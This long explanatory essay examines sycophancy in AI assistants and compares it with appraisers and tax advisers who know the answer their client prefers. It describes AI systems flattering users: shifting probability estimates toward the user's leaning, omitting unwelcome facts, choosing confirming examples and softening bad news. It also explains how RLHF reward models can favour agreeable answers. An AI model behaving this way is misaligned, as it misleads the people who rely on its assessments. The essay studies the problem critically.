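# Candid advice from AI assistants when the person asking has signaled a preferred answer

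## What a stated preference tells an adviser, and what it does not

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to assess things like essays, symptoms, contracts, and business plans. They often reveal which answer they hope for, and the assistant's answer may then shift toward it. Researchers call this sycophancy. The problem is much older than AI, since anyone who gives advice for a living meets clients who have already made up their minds.

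A manager at a garden furniture company gives an AI assistant a plan to start selling in Canada, asks it to assess whether the plan will work, and adds that she is keen to go ahead. She is the principal, meaning the person or body that the adviser works for and that will use the assessment. Her remark is a leaning, which is any stated or implied sign of which answer the principal believes or hopes for. A leaning can be unspoken, as when an expert witness knows which side is paying without anyone mentioning it. The tendency of experts to reach findings that favor the side that hired them is called the allegiance effect.

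The assistant should tell the manager candidly what it concludes, how sure it is, and what the reasons are against the answer she prefers. Her remark complicates this because part of it may be relevant to the question.

### Goal, evidence and pressure

Part of the remark states a goal, which is to get the company into Canada, and an adviser working for her should look for the version of the plan most likely to achieve it. Her goal also bears on the recommendation, though it cannot change the plan's chance of success. Suppose the launch costs $100,000 and brings in $300,000 if it works. At a 40% chance of success the expected return is $120,000, so an adviser can think the plan will probably fail and still recommend it, provided she can afford to lose the money.

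The remark may also be evidence, in which case an adviser who ignores it loses information. She may have run launches before, or spent a week talking to Canadian retailers, and left that out of the document. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) start from the position that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence in *BASIL*, a framework for measuring sycophancy in language models.

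The adviser is also under pressure to agree. She is senior, a "no" will disappoint her, and she may take her next question elsewhere. None of this is evidence about whether Canadians will buy the furniture, so it should not influence the advice.

One short remark can contain all of this, and its wording alone will not separate the parts, but a comparison can help. Atwell and colleagues ask a model for the same probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from an unnamed third party, and with that same opinion coming from the user. The shift caused by the third party's opinion shows roughly how much such an opinion is worth as evidence, and any further shift when the user holds it counts as sycophancy. In the manager's case, if the opinion of a colleague with her track record would move the assistant from 40% to 52%, and her own opinion moves it to 60%, the last eight points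 are due to pressure. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is imperfect, because a prompt that mentions only a favorable third party already hints at what the user thinks.

An assessment is independent if it would have been the same had the person asking preferred the opposite answer, setting aside any evidence the preference itself provides. *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy in language models, also takes a counterfactual approach.

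### What her endorsement is worth

Suppose the assistant reads the plan before it learns what she thinks, and gives it a 40% chance of success. This is a blind assessment, meaning one made without knowing the principal's leaning.

Now add her endorsement. Its weight depends on how she behaves when plans are good and when they are bad. Say she endorses 80% of the plans that go on to work and 50% of those that fail. Out of 100 plans like this one, 40 would work, and she would endorse 32 of them. The other 60 would fail, and she would endorse 30 of those. So 62 plans get her endorsement and 32 of the 62 work, which is about 52%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in one line:

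P(works | she endorses) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.62 ≈ 0.52

If she endorses every plan, her endorsement doesn't help distinguish good plans from bad ones, and the estimate stays at 40%. If she were a better judge, backing 80% of the good plans and only 20% of the bad ones, her support would raise it to 73%. If she opposed the plan, the original rates would lower the estimate to 21%. The 52% and the 21%, weighted by how often she gives each verdict, average to 40%. An adviser who updates properly therefore doesn't drift toward "yes" overall. An adviser who raises the estimate when she is enthusiastic but never lowers it when she has doubts is not weighing evidence.

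The move from 40% to 52% is warranted updating, which means changing an assessment exactly as much as the evidence in the principal's statement justifies. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, also use Bayes' rule to judge whether an update is warranted, but concede that the quantities it needs are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. Here, for example, nobody has a record of the manager's past endorsements. The rates must also describe what she adds beyond the document. If her enthusiasm comes from the sales forecast on page three, which the assistant has already read, it adds little or no evidence.

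The assistant can ask her why she is keen, though, which is better than guessing at her record. Her answer might be much stronger evidence than the endorsement alone if a distributor has signed a contract, or weaker if she just has a good feeling about Canada.

### Counting her view twice

Suppose the assistant reports 52% and nothing else. The manager takes this for an outside opinion and combines it with her own favorable one. Her endorsement multiplies the odds of success by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The assistant has already applied that factor once, raising the odds from 2:3 to about 1.07:1. She applies it again and gets about 1.71:1, or 63%, although neither of them has learned anything new about Canada. If she returns to the assistant with her firmer view and they repeat the process, the figure reaches 73%.

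Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and people make it even when they know about the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate accurately how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced a noisy estimate. In one task these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw the 12 directly but received the other three through intermediaries, each of whom had averaged a computer's number with the 12. Those subjects therefore saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew the set-up and could have undone the averaging, but a considerable fraction treated the four reports as roughly independent. Averaging the reports gives about 9.9, which is too high because all four include the 12.

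Professionals do something similar with AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated their own information and an AI's predictions as statistically independent. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. The same tendency could offset the manager's double counting, so the 63% figure shows the effect of full double counting and doesn't predict what she will conclude. In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a person who neglects the overlap between her information and the AI's can make worse decisions with a weak AI's recommendation than with none. An assistant that incorporates the manager's opinion into its answer increases that overlap.

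The assistant can fix this by reporting the two figures separately, 40% on the plan alone and about 52% after counting her endorsement, and stating what it assumed about her track record. She can then adjust the 40% for what she knows or take the 52% as it stands. If she sees only the 52%, she can't tell whether to adjust it. The 40% is probably more useful, since she knows her actual reasons and the assistant may know only that she has some. Some experimental evidence supports showing people the separate inputs. In the published version of their study, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) report that directing people's attention to the underlying independent signals had large effects on their beliefs.

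An assistant that has already read her remark cannot easily produce a figure uninfluenced by it. She can get one by submitting the plan in a new conversation without the remark.

### Two opposite errors

The warranted answer is 52%, and an assistant can miss it in either direction. Sycophancy means shifting an assessment, or choosing what to leave out of it, to favor the person's leaning more than the evidence justifies. An assistant that answers 70% because she is keen is being sycophantic. Contrarianism means shifting an assessment away from the leaning, or resisting good evidence, in order to appear or be scored as independent. An assistant is being contrarian if it answers 30% because a critical reply looks more rigorous, or if it stays at 40% for the same reason after she produces the distributor's contract.

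The outcome does not determine which error, if any, the adviser made. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time. Even if the Canadian launch succeeds, an adviser who said 70% to please the person asking was still flattering them.

Both errors need attention because a crude fix for one produces the other. An adviser who never changes position cannot be sycophantic, and Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well on their measure of deference. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish "Unsupported-Yielding" from "Rational-Updating" and describe the task as selectively keeping the useful changes of mind while cutting the others.

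Sycophancy also does damage that outlasts the single answer. People who cannot check an adviser's accuracy may judge it by how often it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains that this cue is sensible only if the judgments are independent. If the assistant adjusts its answers to match the manager's views, its agreement makes it look reliable to her even though it shows only that the assistant has adjusted.

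### Misleading with true sentences

The error so far has been a wrong number, but an adviser can also mislead the manager without writing anything false, which is harder to catch.

The easiest way is omission. The assistant describes the strong demand and the sound pricing but leaves out that the plan has no budget for customs duties. She might not think to ask what is missing. In the experiments reported in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some people fully corrected for information kept from them, but many formed beliefs as if it did not exist.

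Choice of evidence works in much the same way, and Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that it can mislead even a perfectly rational listener. Suppose a person tells a chatbot their guess, and the chatbot supplies examples that fit it. The person takes the examples for a fair sample of the world and updates on them by Bayes' rule. But the examples were chosen to fit the guess, so the update is circular. Averaged over many such people, beliefs end up exactly where they began, while each person grows more and more certain of their own guess.

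Batista and Griffiths then tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot gave them further sequences, all of which were supposed to obey the true rule in the conditions compared here. When the chatbot picked sequences to fit the participant's current guess, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the sequences came from a random list. Picking sequences to contradict the guess gave 14.1%, which was not reliably better than picking them to confirm it. This is only one puzzle, but the pattern is what one would expect if people are helped by evidence chosen without regard to their leaning, rather than by evidence chosen to oppose it.

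Tone and stated confidence can also mislead. Botas and colleagues imagine an employee whose boss is convinced that a deal will close. The employee has met the clients and is nearly certain that it won't, but tells the boss that it "might not work out but there is still hope". This is literally true, but it leaves the boss far too optimistic. In the garden-furniture case, an assistant would mislead in the same way if it called the plan bold and thorough, then mentioned "some execution risk" when it estimated a 60% chance of failure.

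### How an AI assistant comes under pressure

A human adviser who slants an answer to please a client is usually protecting a fee or a job. An AI assistant has neither to protect, but the way its developers train it can make it tend to agree with the user.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers to better predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a base model that, given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers next train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so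 that it responds like an assistant. Further rounds of training refine how it behaves.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is one of those rounds. The language model writes responses to a prompt, people or a model of their ratings score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The method suits qualities such as warmth and clarity, which people recognize more easily than they can define. RLHF is now only one part of the process, and Lambert describes a newer technique that rewards answers a program can verify, as in mathematics. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company considers when it sets rewards.

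People cannot read every response that training generates, so developers train a reward model on human comparisons to score them. Raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model, usually a modified language model, learns to give each answer a score r, such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Suppose raters compare a candid and an encouraging reply to the manager, and 60% pick the encouraging one. A reward model that fits their choices will score that reply about 0.4 points higher, and RLHF will push the assistant toward encouragement, although nobody decided that it should flatter managers. Raters often, but not always, choose the accurate answer. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses.

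### When the principal wants support

The manager may have good reasons for not wanting an assessment. The board may have already approved the Canadian launch, so she now needs the best possible pitch to retailers. Or she may be nervous. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day and offers two replies, one blunt and one warm. Either reply might help, but criticizing the choice of topic that late would not.

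The assistant's response should depend on what she asks for. If she asks for a pitch, it should write a persuasive one. Similarly, Botas and colleagues don't consider it sycophantic to give talking points to someone preparing to defend school uniforms in a debate. If she asks whether the plan will work, the assistant should give her an assessment, however keen she sounds. Her keenness can still reasonably affect how gently the assistant delivers bad news and how much of the reply it devotes to fixing the plan.

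Requests that rest on a doubtful claim are an exception when somebody will rely on that claim. Botas and colleagues describe a doctor who states that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report arguing for discharge. If the symptoms do suggest a serious risk, the assistant should correct the premise, even though the doctor asked only for a piece of writing. It need not refuse, since it can often write the report and flag the doubt. The same applies to the manager's pitch if it promises retailers a delivery date that the plan cannot meet.

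Many requests, such as "What do you think of my plan?", could be for either an assessment or support. Her enthusiasm alone isn't a good reason for an assistant to assume she wants support. It can ask her which she wants, or give a brief assessment and then offer to help with the launch.

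## Home appraisers who are told the agreed price

A mortgage lender that orders an appraisal wants an assessment of what the home would sell for if the borrower stopped paying. In the United States, the lender also sends the appraiser the sale contract, so the appraiser knows from the start the price that nearly everyone involved hopes to see confirmed. The lender is the principal here, and the contract price is the leaning. Economists can measure the effect of knowing the price unusually well because Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, collects millions of appraisals.

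### Why everyone wants the same number

Fannie Mae's *Opportunities to Improve the Value of Appraisals* (2016) describes the goal of an appraisal as an unbiased estimate of the home's value as collateral. To judge its risk, the lender must divide the loan amount by the appraised value or the contract price, whichever is lower.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 and wants to borrow $240,000, or 80%. Above 80%, borrowers generally have to pay for mortgage insurance. An appraisal of $300,000 or more leaves the loan unchanged. An appraisal of $290,000 makes the loan 82.8% of the appraised value. The buyer must then find another $8,000 in cash, accept a more expensive loan, persuade the seller to cut the price, or walk away.

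*Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues, 2018), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, notes that when a sale collapses, the lender loses a profitable loan, the seller and the agents have to find another buyer, and the buyer has to find another house. Buyers have mixed interests, though, because a low appraisal also helps them negotiate a lower price. Research the paper cites found that a low appraisal raised the chance of a price cut from 8% to 51%.

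Appraisers depend on lenders for repeat business. Agarwal, Song and Yao (2017), in *Relational Contracts, Reputational Concerns, and Appraiser Behavior*, studied about 3.7 million appraisals from 2012 to 2015. One extra appraisal below the contract price in a month reduced the appraiser's later business from that lender by 3.7%. Lenders also gave less work to appraisers who valued homes far above the contract price. Appraisers therefore risked the least business by valuing homes at the contract price or slightly above it.

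Lenders still have a legitimate reason to send appraisers the contract, because the price is relevant to the home's value and the contract shows the terms behind it, such as whether the seller is helping to pay for the buyer's financing. Guidance quoted by the Sacramento Appraisal Blog (2015) requires the lender to send the appraiser an updated copy if the parties amend the contract.

### The same homes, valued twice

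Measuring how the agreed price affects an appraisal requires another appraisal of the same home, made without knowing the price. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, found 8,533 such pairs. Fannie Mae had taken over these homes after foreclosure and hired a local appraiser to value each one before listing it. Once a buyer had agreed a price and applied for a mortgage, the buyer's lender ordered another appraisal. The two appraisals were no more than six months apart, with an average gap of 82 days, and nobody altered the homes in between.

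| | Price unknown | Price known |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the contract price | 44.7% | 92.7% |
| Exactly at the contract price | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Within 10% of the contract price | 60.6% | 84.3% |
| Average distance from the contract price | 1.0% below | 4.0% above |

The informed appraisers' values were 4.2% higher on average, after allowing for changes in local house prices. Eriksen and colleagues later estimated the difference at 4.2% to 8.3%.

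These were foreclosed homes in a fairly calm market, but the informed appraisals closely resembled 3.75 million others from ordinary purchases, of which 92.4% were at or above the contract price. The two appraisers' different clients are a harder problem. The first appraiser worked for an owner who wanted a figure to help market the home, and the second for a lender with a deal to close. The comparison therefore captures the effect of knowing the price together with any wish to please the lender. The two are hard to separate in practice, since an appraiser who wants to save a deal has to know what value would save it.

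### Four steps to a higher value

An appraiser describes the home, picks recent sales of similar homes (called comparables), adjusts their prices for differences from the home being appraised, and weighs the adjusted prices to reach one value. Eriksen and colleagues checked whether the contract price influenced each step.

Knowing the agreed price had little effect on how appraisers described the homes. Those who knew it rated the homes slightly better, by 0.3 points on a six-point scale of condition and 0.1 on a similar scale of quality. But the two appraisers of a home often disagreed, with either one giving the higher rating, and their condition ratings matched only 56% of the time. Much of this disagreement looks like confusion about the rating categories.

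Informed and blind appraisers differed more in their choice of comparables, where a leaning can bias the search for evidence. Informed appraisers used an average of 3.8 comparables, against 6.4 for blind appraisers. The average sale price of their comparables was above the contract price in about 81% of cases, compared with 68% for blind appraisers.

The adjustments widened the gap between the blind and informed appraisers. Many of the foreclosed homes were the cheapest in their neighborhoods, so the comparables tended to be better houses, and accurate adjustments would usually lower the comparables' prices. The blind appraisers' adjustments lowered the average comparable from 8.4% to 2.3% above the contract price, while the informed appraisers' adjustments lowered it only from 7.9% to 5.9% above.

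Appraisers have the most freedom in choosing how much weight to give each comparable. For example, three comparables might have adjusted prices of $290,000, $296,000 and $305,000 when the home is under contract at $300,000. Their simple average is $297,000, which would endanger the sale. An appraiser who gives the third a weight of 60% and the others 20% each gets $300,200. Informed appraisers nearly always chose weights that raised the estimate when the simple average fell short of the contract price, but rarely when it already reached that price. The blind appraisers' weighting did not shift abruptly at the contract price.

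*The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, is a larger study of this last step, covering 6.5 million purchase appraisals from 2013 to 2017. The simple average of the adjusted comparables reached the contract price for 75% of homes, while the final value reached it for 92%, a difference of over 1.1 million homes. Appraisers used weights to raise the value to the contract price or beyond in 69% of cases where the average was below it, but weighted the value down below the price in less than 0.5% of cases where the average was above it.

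Appraisers can properly weight comparable houses unequally, since the nearest or most similar house deserves more weight. The result barely changed when Eriksen and colleagues accounted for this, for rounding, and for each appraiser's habits. Appraisers were also a little more likely to reach the contract price through weighting when they dealt with the loan officer or broker they worked with most often.

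All this could happen without any intent to deceive, since an appraiser who knows the price may sincerely find the comparable that supports it more convincing. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, 2024) found behavior that is harder to excuse. It checked whether appraisers who used the same past sale as a comparable in several appraisals described it the same way each time. An appraiser who needs a higher value can support it by understating the size or quality of a comparable. If a small, shabby house sold for $300,000, a larger and smarter one should be worth more.

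Some appraisers gave the same comparable a worse description when the contract price of the home they were valuing exceeded a computer's estimate. Renovations can't easily explain this. *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, an earlier draft of the study, points out that appraisers describe a comparable as it was when it sold and do not revisit it. Among appraisers who had reused comparables, 31.2% significantly understated at least one feature on more than a tenth of their appraisals. Not every understatement is deliberate, but careless mistakes would not depend on whether the contract price needed support.

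### The contract price is also evidence

A buyer and a seller agreed on the contract price with their own money at stake, and they may know things about the house that aren't in the sales records. An appraiser who learns the price should therefore move their estimate toward it. In Calem and colleagues' model, an honest appraiser's best estimate is a weighted average of the contract price and the value that recent sales suggest. If the price is $300,000 and the two deserve equal weight, the estimate should be $295,000 when the sales suggest $290,000, and $305,000 when they suggest $310,000.

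An appraiser who treats the contract price as evidence should move an estimate closer to that price, but not past it. A home that looks overpriced on the other evidence should still look overpriced afterward, only less so. The blind appraisers valued 55% of the homes below the contract price. If the informed appraisers had given the price only the weight it deserved as evidence, they should have valued around half of the homes below it, allowing for the 1.6% average rise in local prices between the two appraisals. They valued 7% below it. Their values should also have averaged close to the contract price, but they averaged 4.0% above it.

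In Calem and colleagues' data on 1.3 million mortgage applications from 2013 to 2015, appraisers valued 25.6% of the homes above the contract price by no more than 1%, and only 0.7% below it by the same margin. Calem and colleagues consider the possibility that appraisers simply defer to the contract price when their own figure is very close to it. That would explain the imbalance only if appraisers deferred almost entirely when their own figure was too low for the deal.

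Some other evidence of inflated appraisals is weaker because it relies on automated valuation models, which estimate a home's value statistically from property and sales data. *Indicators of Collateral Misreporting*, a study in *Management Science*, shows that unbiased appraisals can look inflated when these models and the appraisals have large errors and loans with low appraisals are rejected. Eriksen and colleagues largely avoided both problems in the repeat-appraisal study by using another human appraisal as the benchmark and including pairs whether or not the sale went through.

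### What lenders and buyers lost

In the data that Calem and colleagues used, about 30% of appraisals matched the contract price exactly, and only 6% fell below it. When an appraisal matches exactly, the lender can't tell whether the home is worth that much or the appraiser raised a lower figure to reach the price. If the figure was raised, a buyer who agreed to overpay loses the chance to find out in time to renegotiate.

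Calem and colleagues also used completed mortgages from 2003 to 2009 to test how well appraisals predicted default, meaning that the borrower fell seriously behind on payments. Automated valuations predicted it better than appraisals did. When the appraised value was at or below the sale price, the size of the gap was unrelated to default, while the automated estimate still helped predict it. Loans whose appraisals exactly matched the price had default rates 0.73 to 0.78 percentage points higher than otherwise similar loans, in a sample where 4.5% defaulted overall.

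This comparison leaves out sales that a low appraisal stopped, so it can't show how many bad loans appraisers prevented. Appraisals above the price did carry useful information about risk, which fits the idea that appraisers had no reason to distort a value that was already high enough.

### What the 2009 code changed

Before 2009, lenders could choose their own appraisers, and some stopped using those who reported values below the contract price. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, sued eAppraiseIT, which managed appraisals for the lender Washington Mutual, for pushing appraisers to support inflated prices. Fannie Mae, its sister company Freddie Mac and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), then agreed with Cuomo on new rules.

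FHFA's *Home Valuation Code of Conduct* prohibits lenders from threatening an appraiser's future business or making the fee depend on the value. Staff who earn commission on loans may not choose the appraiser or discuss the valuation with them. The code also forbids anyone acting for the lender to give the appraiser a "desired value", but allows them to provide the sale contract, which states that value.

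Congress carried the main reforms into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the current federal rule as barring lenders and others involved in the loan from inducing anyone to materially misrepresent a home's value. Many lenders now hire appraisal management companies as intermediaries between their staff and the appraiser.

These changes helped a little. Among the purchase loans that Fannie Mae bought, the share with an appraisal at or above the sale price fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, then rose to 96% by 2015. In the weighting study, appraisers were 3.3 percentage points less likely to reach the contract price through weighting when a management company was involved. The extra distance also caused problems. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission complained about appraisers who traveled from other states and about some who tried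 to value homes without consulting the local sales database.

Appraisers who value a home for a purchase still see the contract price, but the figures from the 2010s may no longer hold exactly, since Hollier (2023), in *FHFA Data Fueling Looks into Appraisal Bias*, reported that the share of appraisals below that price had risen in recent years. Lenders also skip the appraisal on many loans. In March 2026, 28% of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans had an appraisal waiver (Appraisal Institute, 2026), though waivers have historically been much more common for refinancing than for purchases.

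### The case for withholding the price

Eriksen and colleagues propose withholding the contract price from appraisers so that lenders get a blind assessment. The evidence for trying this is strong, but doing it alone would create a new problem. Blind appraisals vary widely, and about 40% of them missed the contract price by more than 10%. If lenders kept using the lower of the contract price and the appraisal, roughly half of all sales could be appraised below the contract price, often because of ordinary error.

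Calem and colleagues calculate that even if the contract price and the appraisal are both right on average, the lower of the two will be too low on average, by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the gap between them. If that standard deviation is 10%, lenders would undervalue homes by about 4%, a downward bias similar in size to the upward one it would replace.

So the rule for using the appraisal would also have to change. Calem and colleagues suggest calculating the loan ratio from the contract price and treating the appraisal as separate information about risk. They also suggest, as do Eriksen and colleagues, letting appraisers report a range so that they don't have to claim to know a home's value to the dollar.

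Another option is to withhold the price only at first. The appraiser would record a value, then read the contract and explain any revision. As with the manager's plan for Canada, the lender would receive both figures, and could see how much the appraiser changed the value after learning the price and why.

Even then, the first figure might not be fully blind, because an appraiser can often look up the seller's asking price. Calem and colleagues note that contract prices frequently match it. The first appraisers in the repeat-appraisal study did not have this problem, because they valued the homes before Fannie Mae put them on the market.

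## Tax advisers who know which answer the client wants

A tax adviser works openly for the client, who nearly always wants to pay less tax. But the client also needs to know how likely a claim is to survive a challenge from the tax authority, and on that question the adviser has to be as impartial as a home appraiser is supposed to be. Experiments with tax professionals have traced how the client's wish affects each stage of the work, from the search for court decisions to the final recommendation.

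### Advocacy and accuracy

Long and Basoglu (2016), in *The impact of task interruption on tax accountants' professional judgment*, asked American tax professionals about a client who had lost money on a part-time business. The client could deduct the loss if the business was a genuine attempt to make a profit, but not if it was a hobby, and the facts were ambiguous. An advocate looks for the best case that it was a business, but American rules require "substantial authority" for an aggressive claim. Long and Basoglu put this at a chance of at least 35% to 40% that the claim would survive an audit or a court case. As with the furniture company's Canadian launch, an adviser can properly recommend a claim that will probably fail, provided the estimate of its chances is accurate.

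Suppose an audit is certain, and the deduction saves the client $10,000 if it survives. If it fails, the client owes the tax anyway, plus $5,000 in penalties, interest and fees. At a 45% chance of success, claiming the deduction gains the client $1,750 on average, though a client who dislikes risk might still decline it. At 25%, claiming it loses $1,250 on average. An adviser who says 45% when the right figure is 25% therefore leads the client into a bad bet. An adviser who makes the opposite mistake talks the client out of a claim worth making.

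The client's wish is much weaker evidence than the contract price of a home. People with weak claims want to pay less tax just as much as people with strong ones, so the wish is almost no help in predicting how a court would rule. The client may know useful facts, such as how many hours they spent on the business, but the adviser can ask for those. Shifting the estimate toward an answer because the client prefers it is therefore almost always sycophancy.

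### From the search to the recommendation

In 1999 Bryan Cloyd and Brian Spilker published experiments on how tax professionals search for court precedents when they know what the client wants. According to the summary in *Information Search Behavior and Tax Consultants' Recommendation* (Misra, Sugiri and colleagues, 2020), the professionals concentrated on cases that supported the client, although the opposing cases were more relevant to the client's facts. They then overestimated the client's chance of winning in court and recommended the client's position more strongly, even when the law did not support it.

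This can happen without a single false statement. Suppose 12 court decisions bear on a deduction, and the taxpayer won four of them. An adviser with time to read six finds all four wins and only two of the losses. The taxpayer seems to win 67% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Counting wins is a crude way to judge a claim, but an adviser who weighed the same six decisions more carefully would still be missing six of the eight losses. The appraisers who chose favorable comparable sales had the same problem.

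Misra and colleagues ran an experiment with 82 tax consultants in Indonesia. A client had drafted a tax calculation with several doubtful deductions, and the consultants had 30 minutes to research them in a database of 14 court cases. Some read a note stressing that it was important to accommodate the client, who planned to expand and might bring the firm more work. The others read that the client was ready to accept the best recommendation. The table shows how much of the consultants' attention went to cases that supported the client.

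| Share going to cases that supported the client | Told to accommodate the client | Told the client would accept the best advice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the consultant's ranking of cases | 46.7% | 55.7% |
| Time spent | 46.9% | 69.3% |
| Cases saved | 44.3% | 62.9% |

The consultants under open pressure did research that favored the client less, and gave more conservative advice. Misra and colleagues think that an explicit demand reminds professionals of their duty to be objective. They cite similar experiments by Koch and Salterio, in which auditors under heavy pressure from a client proposed larger corrections to the client's accounts. In a survey reported by The Tax Adviser, a magazine for practitioners, tax professionals said their most challenging dealings were with clients who demanded overly aggressive positions. A relaxed client whose draft already contains the hoped-for answer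 may be a greater danger to the adviser's judgment, because an open demand is easier to notice.

That reading needs some caution because the two notes differed in the kind of client they described as well as in how openly they stated a preference. Every consultant also saw the client's draft, so the experiment cannot show how they would have searched without any sign of the client's preference, or whether those under pressure overcorrected.

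Ewing and Spilker (2021), in *The Interactive Effect of Time Pressure and Client Preference*, found that time pressure led tax professionals to favor the client in their searches. The biased searches raised their estimates of how well the law supported the client, which in turn biased their recommendations.

Even after a balanced search, advisers can give too much weight to the evidence they like. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Effects of Advocacy on Preparers' Evaluations of Judicial Evidence*, Johnson (1993) had 109 tax professionals evaluate court evidence on an ambiguous question and found that the role of advocate contributed to a bias toward supportive evidence. Long and Basoglu gave all 94 participants the same facts and summary of the law, but interrupted some of them with a scheduling task before they reached a judgment. Among people strongly committed to cutting the client's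 tax, those who were interrupted saw more support for the deduction and were more confident of defending it. Only 17 people were both strongly committed and interrupted, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

In some settings, the search for information may not be biased. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies, not specific to tax, in which people's existing preferences did not affect which information they chose but did distort how they evaluated it.

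### A correction that comes too late

Advisers may sense that they are leaning toward the client's preferred answer and try to compensate. In *Do effects of client preference on accounting professionals' information search*, Kadous, Magro and Spilker (2008) separated the effect of the professionals' information search from the effect of what they did afterward. They also varied the client's "practice risk", meaning how much a bad recommendation could harm the adviser, financially or otherwise.

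When practice risk was low, the tax professionals' biased searches led them to judgments favoring the client. They searched more evenly when the risk was high, and their judgments favored the client less. But after accounting for what the searches turned up, Kadous and colleagues found that the professionals tended to adjust their recommendations away from the client's position, regardless of practice risk.

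An adviser like this works from slanted evidence and has no good way of knowing how slanted it is. They could still sincerely say they had been tough on the client, because they thought the evidence favored the claim and recommended something more cautious. A colleague who saw only that last step might even suspect them of contrarianism.

In the example with 12 court decisions, if the adviser who found a 67% success rate subtracts ten percentage points to be safe, the resulting 57% is still far above the correct 33%. A second adviser who reads two wins and four losses gets the correct 33%, but making the same adjustment lowers it to 23%. That estimate is too low and may lead the adviser to talk the client out of a reasonable claim. These numbers are invented, but Kadous and colleagues found the adjustment both among professionals who had searched more evenly and among those who had not.

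Fixing the search is therefore better than discounting its result. An adviser who notices they have read four wins and two losses can look for the other losses.

### Making bad advice expensive

The 2008 experiment suggests that liability can help, since the professionals searched more evenly when they had more to lose from mistakes. But an adviser's losses from a mistake are not the same as the client's, and advisers may be careful only with clients who can harm them.

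Kadous and Magro (2001), in *The Effects of Exposure to Practice Risk on Tax Professionals' Judgements*, gave tax professionals identical transactions for clients who posed different levels of risk to the adviser. For the high-risk client, the professionals gave more weight to negative information about outcomes when they estimated the chance of success, and they recommended the aggressive position less strongly. The transaction's chance of surviving a challenge was the same for both clients, so the estimates should have been the same, even though it can make sense for an adviser to be more careful with a client who is likely to cause trouble.

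Tougher penalties can also discourage advisers from looking for legitimate savings. An experiment in the Journal of the American Taxation Association (1994) tested a strict liability penalty, which applies even to people who were not careless. Commercial tax preparers put less effort into finding items that might expose them to the penalty, while certified public accountants put in more. The penalty had little effect on how aggressively either group handled ambiguous questions, where sycophancy is most likely to matter.

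The client's value to the firm has a similarly uneven effect. Vermeer, Spilker and Curatola asked 133 tax professionals whether a client's songwriting was a business or a hobby, in an experiment summarized in The Tax Adviser's *Practitioners can benefit from academic tax research* (2020). Clients of moderate economic importance received the most aggressive advice. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that as a client becomes more important, the risks of aggressive advice eventually outweigh the rewards. Portland State University's *The Sympathy Factor* describes another experiment, in which professionals were more likely to favor a client when they sympathized with the client's reason for needing the money.

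### What a supervisor can catch

In many firms, junior staff research the law and write a memo, which a supervisor reviews. *The Influence of Biased Tax Research Memoranda on Supervisors' Initial Judgments* (Barrick, Cloyd and Spilker, 2004) tested whether this review catches a slanted memo, using a case in which the client's position had no "realistic possibility" of success on its merits, so the correct advice was unwelcome.

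Supervisors found correct advice that went against the client's preferred position more persuasive in a balanced memo than in a one-sided memo with the same conclusion. This suggests that candid advisers can make bad news more convincing by presenting the client's side fairly. But when both memos were one-sided, supervisors were more persuaded by the one that wrongly favored the client than by the one that correctly went against the client. They partly noticed the slant, and asked staff who wrote biased memos to do more rework.

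A supervisor's own opinion can make it harder to notice that a staff report isn't objective. *The Effect of Staff Accountant Objectivity in the Review and Decision Process* found that whether a report confirmed a manager's or partner's initial opinion influenced how objective they thought it was.

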